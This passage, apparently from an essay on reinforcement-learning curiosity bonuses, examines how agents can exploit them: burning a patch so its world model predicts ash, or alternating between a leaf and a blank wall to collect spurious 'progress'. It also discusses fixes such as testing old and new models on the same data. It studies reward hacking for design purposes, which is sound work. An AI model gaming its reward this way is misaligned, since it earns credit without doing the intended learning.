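One experiment used a situation similar to the one in the dark-room debate. Enemies chased an agent through a house with a safe room at the far end, and the doors changed place in every episode. The agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in return for much less later. This somewhat supports the long-term reply, but the agent explored enough to reach the safe room only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been.

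The researchers also preloaded an agent's model with a picture of a *Tetris* board in a checkerboard pattern. The agent then arranged the falling blocks to look like the picture, so its "prediction" worked as a goal.

Keeping a *Tetris* board tidy is sensible, unlike burning the patch. People build houses for much the same reason, to avoid being surprised by the weather. But building a house doesn't in itself teach anyone anything about the weather, and these agents likewise received their reward for controlling what happened to them, whether or not they learned how their world worked.

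### Which curiosity bonuses reward predictability

A bonus for prediction error gives an agent no lasting reason to make the world predictable. If the agent burns a patch of ground to ash and its world model learns to predict ash, the error falls to zero and so does the bonus. Training the world model does favour low loss, but only the policy chooses actions such as lighting a fire. The bonus has the opposite fault, because it may keep the agent in front of a noisy television, where unpredictable noise keeps the error high.

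An agent can earn a bonus for progress without learning anything if designers measure progress carelessly. Nagel quotes Oudeyer and Kaplan's warning against simply comparing an agent's recent errors with its earlier ones. Suppose a robot watches a leaf in the wind, with a loss of 3 bits per look, and then turns to a white wall, where its loss is 0. By this measure it has made 3 bits of progress, although it has learned nothing. If the bonus ignores increases in loss, the robot can turn back to the leaf without penalty and collect another 3 bits by facing the wall again.

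The same measure would reward the fire. If ten species each have an even chance of survival, predicting which ones survive has an expected loss of 10 bits, and the fire reduces this to 0.

Schmidhuber's rule of testing the old and new models on the same data removes these rewards. Both versions of the robot's model have a loss of 3 bits on the leaf and zero on the wall, so the difference is zero each time. If the old model already predicted that fire leaves ash, burning the patch brings no reward either. If it did not, the agent is rewarded only once for learning what fire does, which is a real discovery.

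This solution resembles Carr's. The test uses records of past events, which the agent cannot change, so it can improve its score only by changing its model. A fire would also reduce the agent's future bonuses, because the agent might have kept finding new patterns in the plants for years but would soon learn all it could from the ash.

Information gain gives a similar result if it measures what an agent learns about how the world works. But a bonus for certainty about the *present state* of the world would give the agent all 10 bits for the fire if it compared the agent's uncertainty before the fire with its uncertainty afterwards. To prevent this, designers would have to count only what the agent learns by looking after it has acted. The agent would then get nothing for looking at ash it already expected, but it would still get a reward for lifting a cup to see how a coin had landed.
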